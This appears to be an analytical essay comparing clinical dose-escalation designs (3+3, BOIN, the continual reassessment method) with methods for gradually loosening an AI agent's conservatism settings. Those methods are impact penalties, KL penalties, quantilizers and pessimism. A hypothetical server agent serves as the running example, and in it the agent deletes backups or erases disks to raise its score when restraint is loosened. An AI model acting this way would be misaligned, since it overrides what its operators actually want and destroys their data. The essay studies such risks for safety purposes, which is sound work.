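# Dose-escalation trial designs as a template for gradually loosening AI conservatism

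## Phase I trials and AI conservatism settings

A Phase I clinical trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. Doctors begin with a dose they expect to be safe, watch for side effects, and raise the dose in steps until they reach the highest one whose risk they are willing to accept. Work on AI safety contains a similar idea. An AI system that pursues a goal can have an adjustable setting that keeps it close to cautious, familiar behaviour. Its operators could start with that setting very tight and relax it gradually until the system does useful work. Statisticians have spent decades on the drug problem, but how much of their work applies to AI is an open question.

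### What a Phase I trial is for

In a Phase I trial, investigators look for the highest dose that people can take before side effects reach an unacceptable rate, according to Braun (2014) in *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials*. They look for the highest dose because they commonly expect a less toxic dose of a cancer drug to be less effective. The FDA, the American drug regulator, says that a Phase I study usually takes several months and includes 20 to 100 participants, who are either healthy volunteers or people with the disease. For cancer drugs, the participants should always be cancer patients, according to a university guide, UNC's *Phase I Clinical Trials → Trial Design*. *GUIP1*, a paper on software for planning first-in-human cancer trials, notes that participants in these trials have no other treatment left.

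Investigators count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), which are side effects severe enough to weigh against raising the dose. They have to define what qualifies as a DLT before the trial starts. Most draw on a standard scale of adverse events that runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death). *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, gives grade 3 or higher as the usual threshold. A DLT need not be life-threatening or permanent, but it should be traceable to the drug. Braun gives the example of a bone marrow transplant, which can itself cause a severe shortage of platelets. If a trial in transplant patients counts platelet shortage as a DLT, the investigators may be unable to tell whether the drug or the transplant caused it.

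The dose–toxicity curve plots the probability of a DLT against the dose, and trial designers expect it to rise. They choose a target toxicity rate, and the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose DLT probability they judge acceptable against that target. *GUIP1* puts the usual target between 20 and 33 per cent. The choice of target is a judgement about how much harm the expected benefit is worth. Millen and Yap, in *Adaptive trial designs*, a short guide for paediatricians, draw the curves for an illustrative drug. With a target of 20 per cent, the MTD is the third dose level, at which the drug works in 45 per cent of patients. Raising the target to 40 per cent moves the MTD to the fifth level, at which the drug works in 70 per cent.

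The curve is unknown when the trial begins. The starting dose comes from animal toxicology or from experience with the drug in other diseases, as *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* explains. Patients then enter in cohorts, small groups (often of three) who receive the same dose. The investigators observe each cohort for a period, usually the first treatment cycle in cancer trials, before choosing the next cohort's dose. The most common rule, the 3+3 design, bases this choice on the number of DLTs among three or six patients, while the continual reassessment method re-estimates the curve after each result.

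Under either method, the early decisions rest on very little data. If the true DLT probability at a dose is 50 per cent, far above any usual target, three patients in a row will still avoid a DLT one time in eight. At 30 per cent, they will do so about one time in three.

More data would help, but investigators can learn how a dose affects people only by giving it to them. Testing every dose on a hundred patients would give a good estimate of the curve, but it would also put a hundred people on each dose that turns out to be too weak or too toxic. Braun observes that in practice, money, time and the supply of patients determine the size of a Phase I trial, rather than a statistical standard of precision, so the final estimate of the MTD is quite uncertain. He also describes a conflict between identifying the MTD for future patients and treating as many current patients as possible at that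 dose. Giving everyone the dose that currently looks best would teach the investigators nothing about the other doses. Escalating too cautiously also leaves more patients on doses too low to help them.

### Four ways to hold an optimizer back

Suppose a company has an AI agent run its servers. The agent can restart machines, move work between them, change configurations, rent or release capacity, and delete storage that looks unused. The company tells it to maximize a score, such as uptime minus the monthly bill. Backups cost money and add nothing to uptime until someone needs one, so an agent that maximizes this score without restraint has a reason to delete them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a larger-scale case of the same fault in *New paper* (2015), its announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on limited optimization, where a system is told to make money on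 the stock market with no regard for whether it crashes the market.

A conservatism setting is a number that fixes how far such an agent may depart from a cautious default. One version is the impact penalty of Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their agent maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is the ordinary score, R measures how much the agent changes the world compared with a world in which nobody managed to switch it on, and μ sets the weight of that change. They want u to have an upper limit, so that no gain in score can buy off an enormous impact. For R, one of their proposals is to take a huge and varied collection of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measure how far the agent's presence shifts the probabilities of their values.

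Suppose that restarting a stuck service gains 2 points of score and has an impact of 1, while packing all the company's work onto a third of its machines gains 10 points and has an impact of 20. Doing nothing scores zero. The agent does nothing if μ is above 2, restarts the service if μ is between about 0.42 and 2, and packs the work onto fewer machines if μ is below about 0.42.

KL regularization is the version in widest use. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) gives to its actions and those that a reference policy gives them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective for language models in a form that comes down to

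$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r is a learned reward. Developers add the penalty because a policy trained on the reward alone may exploit errors in it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call this a common countermeasure, used for all the leading language models of the time, though they go on to argue that it becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the reference is only a predictive model of a trusted policy.

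For the servers, the reference could be how the company's own engineers behave. Suppose they would delete old backups in one case out of a thousand, and that deletion scores 10 points more than the alternatives, which all score the same. The best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The agent then deletes the backups 0.3 per cent of the time with β at 10, 13 per cent with β at 2, and 96 per cent with β at 1.

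Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes as a formal way to optimize somewhat without optimizing too much. The designers supply a trusted distribution of actions, and the agent ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, the server agent copies the engineers' distribution of actions. If q is 0.01, it draws from the best-scoring hundredth of what they might have done, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the engineers, and the known bounds on a quantilizer's harm depend on that cap.

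Pessimism puts the caution into the agent's picture of the world. The agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keeps many models of its environment, each with a probability that it updates as evidence arrives. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a set fraction of its belief, and then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them:

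$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\kappa} V^\pi_\nu .$$

Here V is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true, and κ is the fraction covered (Cohen and Hutter call it β, but we use β for the KL weight). The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, which can be a person or a known-safe policy.

Suppose the server agent finds an unlabelled disk. It has three models in which the disk holds junk, with probabilities of 60, 25 and 11 per cent, and a fourth, at 4 per cent, in which the disk holds the only copy of a database that keeps a service running. With κ at 0.95, the first three models are enough because their probabilities total 96 per cent, and the agent deletes the disk to save money. With κ at 0.97, the agent must also consider the fourth model, so it keeps the disk.

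Lowering any of the four numbers μ, β, q and κ loosens the agent, but this is partly an accident of notation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) builds pessimism into language-model training by replacing the uncertain reward with a worst-case one, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, in which a smaller β means more caution. According to the paper, this coefficient and the KL weight do different jobs and need not be equal, so a single system may have more than one setting to loosen.

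### Why nobody can look up the right setting

The company cannot work out the correct q or μ beforehand, partly because it has not written down its true objective. If the engineers had put everything they care about into the score, including backups and audit logs, the agent could maximize the score and would need no restraint. The right amount of restraint depends on the gap between the score and what the company wants, and nobody has measured that gap.

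*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checked rewards, states formally that the KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference, not on which answers are correct. If two companies have identical agents, scores and engineering habits, but only one keeps a spare copy of its backups off site, the formula doesn't include that difference, and the same penalty coefficient β produces the same behaviour in both. That behaviour is a nuisance for the company with the spare copy, but it may put the other out of business.

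Conservatism can be set too high or too low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty ties the agent to the performance of its reference policy, which may be poor, while a weak one lets the agent exploit faults in its reward. Demski and Garrabrant similarly ask where a quantilizer's trusted distribution comes from, how to estimate its expected error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

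The other obstacle is that the catastrophe has not happened yet. The company's logs may contain thousands of restarts and no case of someone erasing the main disks and the backups together. An estimate from those logs would put the probability at roughly zero, but the logs record only what engineers did, and a loosened agent might try things the engineers never tried. Cohen and Hutter begin from this difficulty, that designers cannot define all the bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment and so cannot program the agent to avoid them all. Drug developers are somewhat better placed because they know to test for liver damage, even though they do not know what dose of a new compound will cause it.

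So the company, like the trial investigators, would have to find its setting by trying settings. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the most obvious option for their own dial. They describe starting with μ so large that the agent does nothing, then reducing it gradually until the agent does something that raises u. But they doubt that this is safe, because the range between useless and dangerous may be very narrow or may not exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limits on the strength of optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of the agent's planning. The medical equivalent is a drug that becomes intolerable before it becomes effective. An escalation trial can at best show that such a drug has no usable dose.

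### The correspondence as a hypothesis

*Enhancing reporting quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trials* (Yap, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2023), a consensus guideline, uses "dose" to cover the frequency, intensity or duration of a treatment as well as the amount, and its examples of treatments include exercise and digital therapies. Calling the looseness of an AI agent a dose is therefore only a small stretch of the term. But it is doubtful whether harm depends on looseness in the way that toxicity depends on dose.

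Toxicity needs the most care to translate. The company cannot use a catastrophe as its dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), because it wants to stop before the first one. It would have to count smaller harms, such as an outage that customers notice, and hope that these become more frequent before anything irreparable happens. The stopping rule carries over more easily. Millen and Yap give two common criteria for ending a trial: a maximum number of patients, and a sufficient number treated at the proposed maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Runs of an agent can replace patients in both.

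The gradual loosening in the table's first row has a precedent in Armstrong and Levinstein's dial. The other pairs are an analogy assembled from the two literatures, and the server figures are invented. Each row is a hypothesis, and the last column gives a finding that would count against it.

| Phase I trial | AI counterpart | In the server example | The match fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Looseness of the conservatism setting | q goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.2 | harm does not rise steadily as the setting loosens |
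| Toxicity (DLT) | A harm, defined before deployment, serious enough to count against loosening | A customer-facing outage of more than ten minutes | catastrophe comes without smaller harms first |
| Starting dose | A setting so tight that the agent barely departs from the safe policy | q = 1, copying the engineers | the engineers' habits are unsafe, or the copy of them is poor |
| Cohort | A batch of runs at one setting, with a review before the next loosening step | One month on three server clusters | the runs share a flaw, so that many runs carry little more information than one |
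| Target rate | The harm rate per run that the operators will accept | One counted outage in 1,000 runs | the acceptable rate is too low to check with any affordable number of runs |
| Stopping rule | Conditions, fixed in advance, for ending or reversing the loosening | Two counted outages in a batch, or no runs left in the budget | tightening the setting comes too late to limit the damage |

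## Escalation by fixed rules: the 3+3 and interval designs

Investigators using a fixed rule decide before the first patient enrolls how they will respond to every possible result. The 3+3 design is the oldest such rule in common use, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so it is easy to see which harms it detects or misses.

### The 3+3 rule

Three patients receive the lowest dose, and the investigators count how many of them have a DLT.

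- If none of the three has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
- If one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. The investigators raise the dose only if none of these three has a DLT.
- If two or more have DLTs, either among the first three patients or among all six, the dose is too toxic and the trial goes no higher.

Investigators differ in what they do after that last result. In the version Braun describes, they stop enrolling and declare the next lower dose the MTD. *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (Hather and Mackey, 2008) describes a stricter version, which requires that six patients have received the lower dose with at most one DLT among them. If only three have received it, three more do, and the trial moves down again if more than one of the six has a DLT.

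### Which doses pass

Let p be the true probability of a DLT at some dose, and assume that patients respond independently. The dose can pass in two ways. All of the first three patients may avoid a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³. Or exactly one of them has a DLT, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three all avoid one, with probability (1 − p)³ again. The total is

$$P(\text{escalate}) = (1-p)^3\left[1 + 3p(1-p)^2\right].$$

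| True DLT probability at the dose | Chance that the investigators escalate past it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is a crude but useful filter for common harms. It rejects a dose that injures half of patients about five times in six, but usually passes one that injures a tenth. It hardly filters out harms that affect fewer than about 5 per cent of patients. A harm that affects one patient in a hundred gets through almost every time, as does one that affects one in a thousand, and a drug with a 1 per cent DLT rate at each of five doses would pass all five in 99.4 per cent of trials. Cancer investigators can accept this because they are looking for a dose with a DLT rate of 20 or 30 per cent and would not stop escalating at 1 per cent. But a 3+3 trial that ends without any DLTs provides almost no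 evidence about rare harms, however grave.

The count doesn't reflect severity either. Strictly applied, the rule responds to one death among three patients by adding three more at the same dose. Norris (2020), in *What Were They Thinking?*, points out that the FDA acts quickly after a death in an early cancer trial and can order a halt by telephone. So protection against fatal doses comes partly from the regulator rather than the rule.

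The dose that the rule selects is uncertain too. Braun gives a made-up trial of three doses in which the rule picks the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that dose's DLT rate extends up to 64 per cent, while the interval for the rejected third dose extends down to 9 per cent. The rule also has no stated target. Hather and Mackey explain that the DLT rate at the dose it selects depends on the shape of the unknown dose–toxicity curve, although many clinicians believe the rate is between 17 and 33 per cent. Braun puts the rate nearer 22 per cent, which he considers rather low for most drugs that kill cancer cells directly.

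Hather and Mackey also calculate the 3+3's worst-case chance of ending on an unacceptably toxic dose. In the worst case, the toxicity rate stays at zero up to some dose, then jumps to an unacceptable level and stays there, because nothing at the lower doses can stop the trial before it reaches the toxic ones. If the rate jumps to 25 per cent, the 3+3 has a 57 per cent chance of ending on such a dose. By the same formula, the chance is about 12 per cent if the rate jumps to 50 per cent.

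### Accelerated titration

A 3+3 trial treats at least three patients at every dose, including doses too low to help them. In accelerated titration, a common remedy, investigators treat one patient per dose until the first DLT and then switch to cohorts of three. Hather and Mackey note that the original 1997 version also let investigators raise a patient's dose during the trial.

The extra speed makes the early steps less safe. With a single patient per dose, the trial escalates past a dose with a 30 per cent DLT rate 70 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent under the full 3+3 rule. For a dose with a 50 per cent DLT rate, the figures are 50 and 17 per cent. Hather and Mackey examine a similar hybrid that starts with single patients and switches to the 3+3 after the first DLT. With the worst-case jump to 25 per cent, it has a 74 per cent chance of ending on a bad dose.

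### The Bayesian optimal interval design

Like the 3+3, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) has the convenience of rules written in advance, but it lets investigators choose a target toxicity rate. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a replacement for the 3+3. After each cohort, investigators calculate the share of all patients treated so far at the current dose who have had a DLT, and compare it with two boundaries. For a target of 30 per cent, they raise the dose if the share is at or below 0.236, lower it if the share is at or above 0.358, and otherwise keep it the same.

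With three patients at a dose, this gives the same first moves as the 3+3: go up after no DLTs, stay after one, and go down after two. With six patients, two DLTs would reject the dose under the 3+3, but under BOIN the observed rate of 0.333 lies between the boundaries, so the next cohort receives the same dose. BOIN trials also continue until they reach their planned number of patients, and investigators can return to a dose they left earlier. At the end, the investigators choose the MTD by fitting a rising curve to the results from all the doses.

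The FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* of BOIN sets out where the boundaries come from. Call the target φ. The designers consider three possible DLT rates for the current dose: φ itself, a rate φ₁ that is low enough to justify going up, and a rate φ₂ that is high enough to require going down. The default values are 0.6φ and 1.4φ. If the three are equally likely beforehand, the boundaries that minimize the chance of a wrong decision are

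$$\lambda_e = \frac{\log\frac{1-\phi_1}{1-\phi}}{\log\frac{\phi(1-\phi_1)}{\phi_1(1-\phi)}}, \qquad \lambda_d = \frac{\log\frac{1-\phi}{1-\phi_2}}{\log\frac{\phi_2(1-\phi)}{\phi(1-\phi_2)}}.$$

Each boundary is the observed rate at which the data fit the target and one of its neighbours equally well. For φ = 0.30, the neighbours are 0.18 and 0.42, and the formulas give boundaries of 0.236 and 0.3585. Neither formula includes the number of patients, so the investigators can use the same two boundaries throughout the trial. During the review, BOIN's designers changed the rule so that investigators lower the dose only when the rate exceeds the upper boundary, not when the two are equal. With a 30 per cent target this makes no practical difference, because in a trial of ordinary size no number of DLTs gives a rate exactly equal to the boundary.

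BOIN also has a rule for permanently eliminating a dose. MD Anderson, the Texas cancer centre where Yuan works, recommends eliminating a dose if the probability that its true DLT rate exceeds the target, given the data so far, is above 0.95. All higher doses are eliminated too, as Kojima (2022) explains in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, and the trial stops if the lowest dose is eliminated. Suppose that the target is 30 per cent and that every DLT rate was equally plausible at the start. After two DLTs in three patients, the probability of excess toxicity is about 0.92, so the investigators lower the dose but may return to it later. The probability is about 0.99 after three DLTs in three patients and about 0.97 after four in six, so either result eliminates the dose permanently.

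The FDA accepted BOIN as fit for purpose in its standard form. It also warned that the method may misrepresent the relationship between dose and toxicity if toxicity appears late or does not rise steadily with dose.

### How often the rules find the right dose

Since nobody knows the true MTD in a real trial, statisticians compare designs by simulation. They assume a true DLT rate for each dose, run thousands of simulated trials and count how often each design picks the right dose.

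Yuan and colleagues simulated trials with five doses and 30 patients, using 16 sets of true toxicity rates for each of four target rates and running 10,000 trials per set. When a 3+3 trial stopped early, they treated the remaining patients at the dose it had selected, so that the designs had similar numbers of patients. BOIN was generally more likely than the 3+3 to select the correct MTD, and it treated more patients at that dose.

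Kojima simulated trials with six doses, 36 patients and a target DLT rate of 30 per cent. Across six sets of true DLT rates, BOIN picked the correct dose between 37 and 77 per cent of the time. He did not include the 3+3, but we can use the escalation formula above to calculate results for the simple version, which stops at the first dose that fails. The comparison below uses his hardest case for BOIN, where the true DLT rates are 6, 8, 12, 18, 30 and 41 per cent, so the fifth dose is correct.

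| Design | Picks too low a dose, or none | Picks the correct dose | Picks too high a dose | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3, simple version (calculated from the formula) | 71% | 21% | 9% | about 17 on average |
| BOIN (Kojima) | 45% | 37% | 18% | 36 |

In this case the 3+3 is much less accurate than BOIN, but it mostly errs by stopping too soon, and it picks an over-toxic dose half as often. It also uses about half as many patients, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. BOIN picks the wrong dose in more than half of trials, though it is often close. In 27 per cent of trials it chose the dose just below the right one, which had a true toxicity rate of 18 per cent.

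With few doses, a more sophisticated design may offer no advantage over the 3+3. *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design* (Hinsley, 2019) simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 found the correct MTD in 45.7 per cent of them on average, while the continual reassessment method found it in 36.1 to 49.3 per cent, depending on its starting assumptions and cohort size. Simulation results like these depend on the true toxicity rates that the statistician assumes, as the FDA's review also cautions.

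### Why investigators keep using the 3+3

Statisticians have criticized the 3+3 for decades with little effect. Yuan and colleagues report that 32 of 34 Phase I trials published in *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2015 used the 3+3 or a close variant. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) covers 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, whose designs varied more: 49 per cent used the standard 3+3 and 42 per cent used accelerated titration.

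The 3+3 is attractive mainly because a doctor can read the whole rule in a minute and judge whether it makes clinical sense. According to *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024), investigators also like its conservative estimates, regard statistical models as black boxes, and worry that they might not be able to overrule a model's recommendation. In the survey reported in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, the most prominent barriers to model-based designs included a lack of suitable training and a shortage of resources for design work before a trial has funding.

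Hather and Mackey partly defend the 3+3. Simulations usually fix all the doses in advance, whereas investigators often fix only the first and set later steps according to the side effects they see. Investigators also now commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the chosen dose before moving on. Simulations may therefore make the 3+3 look clumsier than it is in practice. Yuan and colleagues reply, in effect, that the extra patients come too late to help much, because the 3+3 has no rule for changing the dose if those patients do badly, and investigators have to improvise.

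Investigators using the 3+3 design also have to improvise when a cohort does not have exactly three or six patients, which happens often because people drop out or enrol in bunches. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* found that such deviations made little difference to the performance of BOIN, whose boundaries work for any number of patients.

### What a 3+3 takes for granted about patients

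The escalation formula assumes every patient has the same chance p of a DLT, but some people tolerate far more of a drug than others. Norris asks what investigators must believe about this variation if they consider a 3+3 trial safe enough to run.

In his model, each patient has a personal limit, the dose above which that patient has a DLT. The logarithm of this limit has standard deviation σ across patients. Each dose level is $e^{\delta}$ times the one before. Multiplying a patient's dose by $e^{\kappa}$ makes the toxicity one grade worse. DLTs begin at grade 3 and death is grade 5, so a dose above $e^{2\kappa}$ times the personal limit is fatal.

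A 3+3 trial has only 442 possible paths with four doses and 2,890 with six, so Norris can calculate the expected number of deaths exactly. In trials with four to six doses, he finds that the probability of a death stays below 0.1 if σ < δ < κ and the median patient's limit lies within the range of doses. If each dose is double the last, the inequality requires that more than two thirds of patients have limits between half and twice the median, and that a fatal dose is more than four times the patient's own limit.

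This condition is sufficient for that level of safety but not necessary, so investigators who choose doubling doses are committed only to some belief about σ and κ that keeps deaths acceptably rare, not to exactly these beliefs. Norris complains that they almost never state that belief. His model is simple, and he discloses that he runs a consultancy in the kind of individualized dosing his argument favours. But his demand is fair, because a trial's safety depends on these quantities whether or not anyone writes them down.

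If the step size δ is much smaller than the variation σ between patients, the result of a step depends more on who happened to enrol than on the change in dose. Larger steps give a clearer signal but put patients at greater risk, especially when the margin κ is smaller than σ.

### A 3+3 for the server agent

Suppose the company whose AI agent manages its servers copies the 3+3 literally. Its conservatism setting is the quantilizer's q, which it plans to loosen from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. One server cluster running for one month counts as a patient, and a customer-facing outage counts as a DLT. If three clusters finish the month without an outage, the company moves to the next q. If one has an outage, the company runs three more clusters at the same q. If two or more have outages, it returns to the previous q and stays there.

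For ordinary outages this is a workable plan. If a setting causes them in half of all cluster-months, the company will loosen past it only 17 per cent of the time. But suppose that q = 0.2 also brings a 1 per cent chance per cluster-month that the agent erases the main disks and the backups together. Counting only these losses, the rule would stop the company from loosening further about once in 850 attempts. If the company then ran the agent on 100 clusters at this setting, the chance of at least one such loss in the first month would be 63 per cent. If the loss happened during the trial, the rule, taken literally, would count it as one bad result in three and require three more clusters at the same setting. The company would presumably stop anyway, but it would be relying on its own judgement, whereas in a drug trial the FDA can order a halt by telephone.

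How well the 3+3 catches a harmful setting depends on what the company counts as one patient. Suppose the company will tolerate one outage in 1,000 runs. If it treats each run as a patient, a setting that causes outages at ten times that rate will pass 99.9 per cent of the time. If it treats a cluster-month of 300 independent runs as a patient, the same setting will produce at least one outage in 95 per cent of cluster-months and almost never pass. A setting exactly at the limit will produce at least one in 26 per cent of them, which is close to the range where the 3+3 discriminates best. The company could therefore adapt the rule to a rarer harm by counting more runs as one patient, but the trial would need more runs as the tolerable rate shrinks.

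BOIN accepts any target, but the company would still have to set its own minimum batch size. With a target of one outage in 1,000 runs, BOIN's boundaries are about 0.0008 and 0.0012. An observed rate of zero is below the lower boundary no matter how few runs it is based on, so a single run without an outage would be enough to loosen the setting.

Norris's question also applies here. One cluster may host test pages and another may process payments, and the looseness they can tolerate may differ far more than q = 0.5 differs from q = 0.2. Three clusters may then run without incident only because the company picked sturdy ones. The company would also be relying on the gap between the looseness that causes an outage and the looseness that destroys data being wide, though it has never measured that gap.

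## Escalation by a model: the continual reassessment method

In a 3+3 or BOIN trial, the investigators choose the next step from the results at the current dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM) fits a single curve to the results at every dose tried so far, so a DLT at the fourth dose also raises the estimated risk at the third. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed it in *Continual reassessment method* (1990) to reconcile experimentation with the ethical demands of medical practice. They wanted each patient to receive the dose whose estimated toxicity rate, based on all the results so far, was closest to the target.

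### One curve with one unknown

Before the trial, the investigators write down a guess $s_i$ for the DLT probability at each dose $i$. They then suppose that the true probabilities are

$$p_i = s_i^{\,k}$$

for some unknown positive number k. If k is 1, the guesses are right. Because the guesses lie between 0 and 1, a larger k makes every dose safer than guessed and a smaller k makes every dose more toxic. The 1990 version used a hyperbolic tangent, according to Brock, in *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to trial software, but it has the same form: a fixed number for each dose, raised to an unknown power. The dose in milligrams never enters the calculation.

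The investigators also give each possible k a prior weight w(k). Suppose that $n_i$ patients have received dose $i$ and $x_i$ of them had DLTs. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w(k \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; w(k)\prod_i \left(s_i^{\,k}\right)^{x_i}\left(1-s_i^{\,k}\right)^{n_i-x_i}.$$

The estimated DLT probability at a dose is the average of $s_i^{\,k}$ under these weights, and the next cohort receives the dose whose estimate is closest to the target.

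The method only needs the dose–toxicity curve to be about right near the target, so it can use a single parameter, k, even though one number cannot describe the whole curve. At any given dose, some value of k reproduces the true toxicity rate exactly, even if the curve is then wrong at other doses. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, argue against adding a second parameter because the trial eventually treats nearly everyone at one dose, and results at one dose can determine only one parameter. They report that in the original simulations the one-parameter version did better in trials of up to about 25 patients, even when a two-parameter curve had generated the data.

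One simulated trial had 16 patients, six doses and a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) of 20 per cent. The second dose was the right one, with a true DLT rate of 22 per cent, but the initial guess for it was 7 per cent. After nine patients, two of whom had DLTs at the third dose, the model estimated the second dose's rate at 15 per cent, and the last seven patients all received that dose. The final estimate was 21 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 39.

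### A worked example

This example has four doses with guesses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and a target of 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, k can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, each with equal prior weight.

| DLT probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If k = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| If k = 1 (the guesses) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| If k = 2 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
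| Estimate before the trial | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Estimate after no DLT in three patients at level 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Estimate after one further DLT in three patients at level 3 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Before the trial, the estimate for level 3 is nearest the target, so the original method would start there. Suppose the investigators prefer to start at level 2, and none of the first three patients has a DLT. The probability of that result is 0.32 if k is 0.5, 0.73 if k is 1 and 0.97 if k is 2, so the weights on the three values become 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. The estimate for level 4 falls to 0.28, which is closer to the target of 0.25 than level 3's 0.16. The method would therefore assign the next cohort to level 4, although nobody has yet received level 3. Under a no-skipping rule, that cohort receives level 3 instead.

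One of the three patients at level 3 then has a DLT. The weights change to 0.25, 0.54 and 0.21, and the estimates for levels 3 and 4 rise to 0.23 and 0.36. The trial therefore stays at level 3. With no DLTs it would have moved up to level 4, and with two it would have gone back to level 2.

A 3+3 trial would have made the same moves so far, but the two designs can lead to different decisions after the next cohort. If one of the next three patients has a DLT, making two in six, the 3+3 rejects level 3. With the same results, the CRM estimates the probability of a DLT at level 3 to be 0.27, so the trial stays at that level.

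Three values of k are too few for a real trial. If two of the first three patients at level 2 had had DLTs, most investigators would have wanted to go down to level 1. But even the most toxic of the three curves gives level 2 a DLT probability of only 0.32. The estimates would have been 0.20 for level 1 and 0.29 for level 2, and the trial would have stayed at level 2. Statisticians usually let k vary continuously, which fixes this problem, but a model still can't fit a curve that its designers left out.

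### Restraints on the curve

The no-skipping rule is a later addition to the CRM, and real trials show why investigators want it. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a leukaemia trial with five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre per day, and a target DLT rate of 33 per cent. After three patients at the lowest dose had no DLT, the model's recommended dose was the highest, twelve times as large. The investigators were uncomfortable with that jump and gave 3 mg instead. The trial ended at 5 mg, where 4 of 12 patients had DLTs.

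In a prostate cancer trial, investigators did make such a jump. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, recount that six patients at the third of six doses had no DLTs, so the next cohort received the sixth dose. Three of its four patients had DLTs. By the end of the trial, 11 of 22 patients had had a DLT.

Coherence is a different safeguard, which requires that a design never raise the dose straight after a DLT or lower it straight after a patient without one. The CRM can break this rule when a trial starts below the dose that the prior favours. Suppose the four-dose trial started at level 1 with a single patient, who had a DLT. The estimated DLT risk would rise from 0.09 to 0.19 at level 1, and from 0.14 to 0.27 at level 2. Level 2 would replace level 3 as the dose nearest the target, so the next patient would get a higher dose than the one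 that had just caused a DLT.

Oron and Hoff cite a proof by the statistician Ying Kuen Cheung that the one-parameter CRM cannot do this when the current dose is already the model's recommended dose, so the risk is in the early steps. They describe a trial with 15 dose levels in which the first 16 patients had no DLTs and the investigators went from the fourth level to the seventh. The next two patients both had DLTs, yet the model's recommended dose was the ninth level. The investigators paused the trial, switched to a two-parameter model with a heavier penalty for toxicity, and resumed at the sixth level, which became the MTD.

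Investigators can forbid incoherent steps, but human decisions can also cause them. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin that Wheeler and colleagues describe, patient 26 had a DLT at 4,800 ng/kg. The safety committee then reclassified an earlier DLT, in patient 11, because it had cleared up the same day, and gave patient 27 a dose of 5,600 ng/kg. The decision may have been medically sound, but it shows how much a trial's result can depend on what people decide to count as a DLT.

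The plain CRM treats an estimate of 0.30 as exactly as good as one of 0.20 when the target is 0.25. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, treats overshooting as worse. It limits the posterior probability that the next dose is above the MTD:

$$P(\text{dose exceeds the MTD} \mid \text{data}) \le \alpha,$$

with α often set at 0.25. After the first cohort in the worked example, level 4 is above the MTD if k is 0.5 or 1, which has a probability of 0.52. Level 3 is above it only if k is 0.5, which has a probability of 0.16. Overdose control therefore selects level 3 with no need for a no-skipping rule. It can also be very cautious. After the one DLT at level 3, the probability that k is 0.5 rises to 0.253. Levels 2 and 3 are both too toxic under that curve, so a strict limit of 0.25 would send the trial down to level 1. Having only three curves exaggerates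 the drop.

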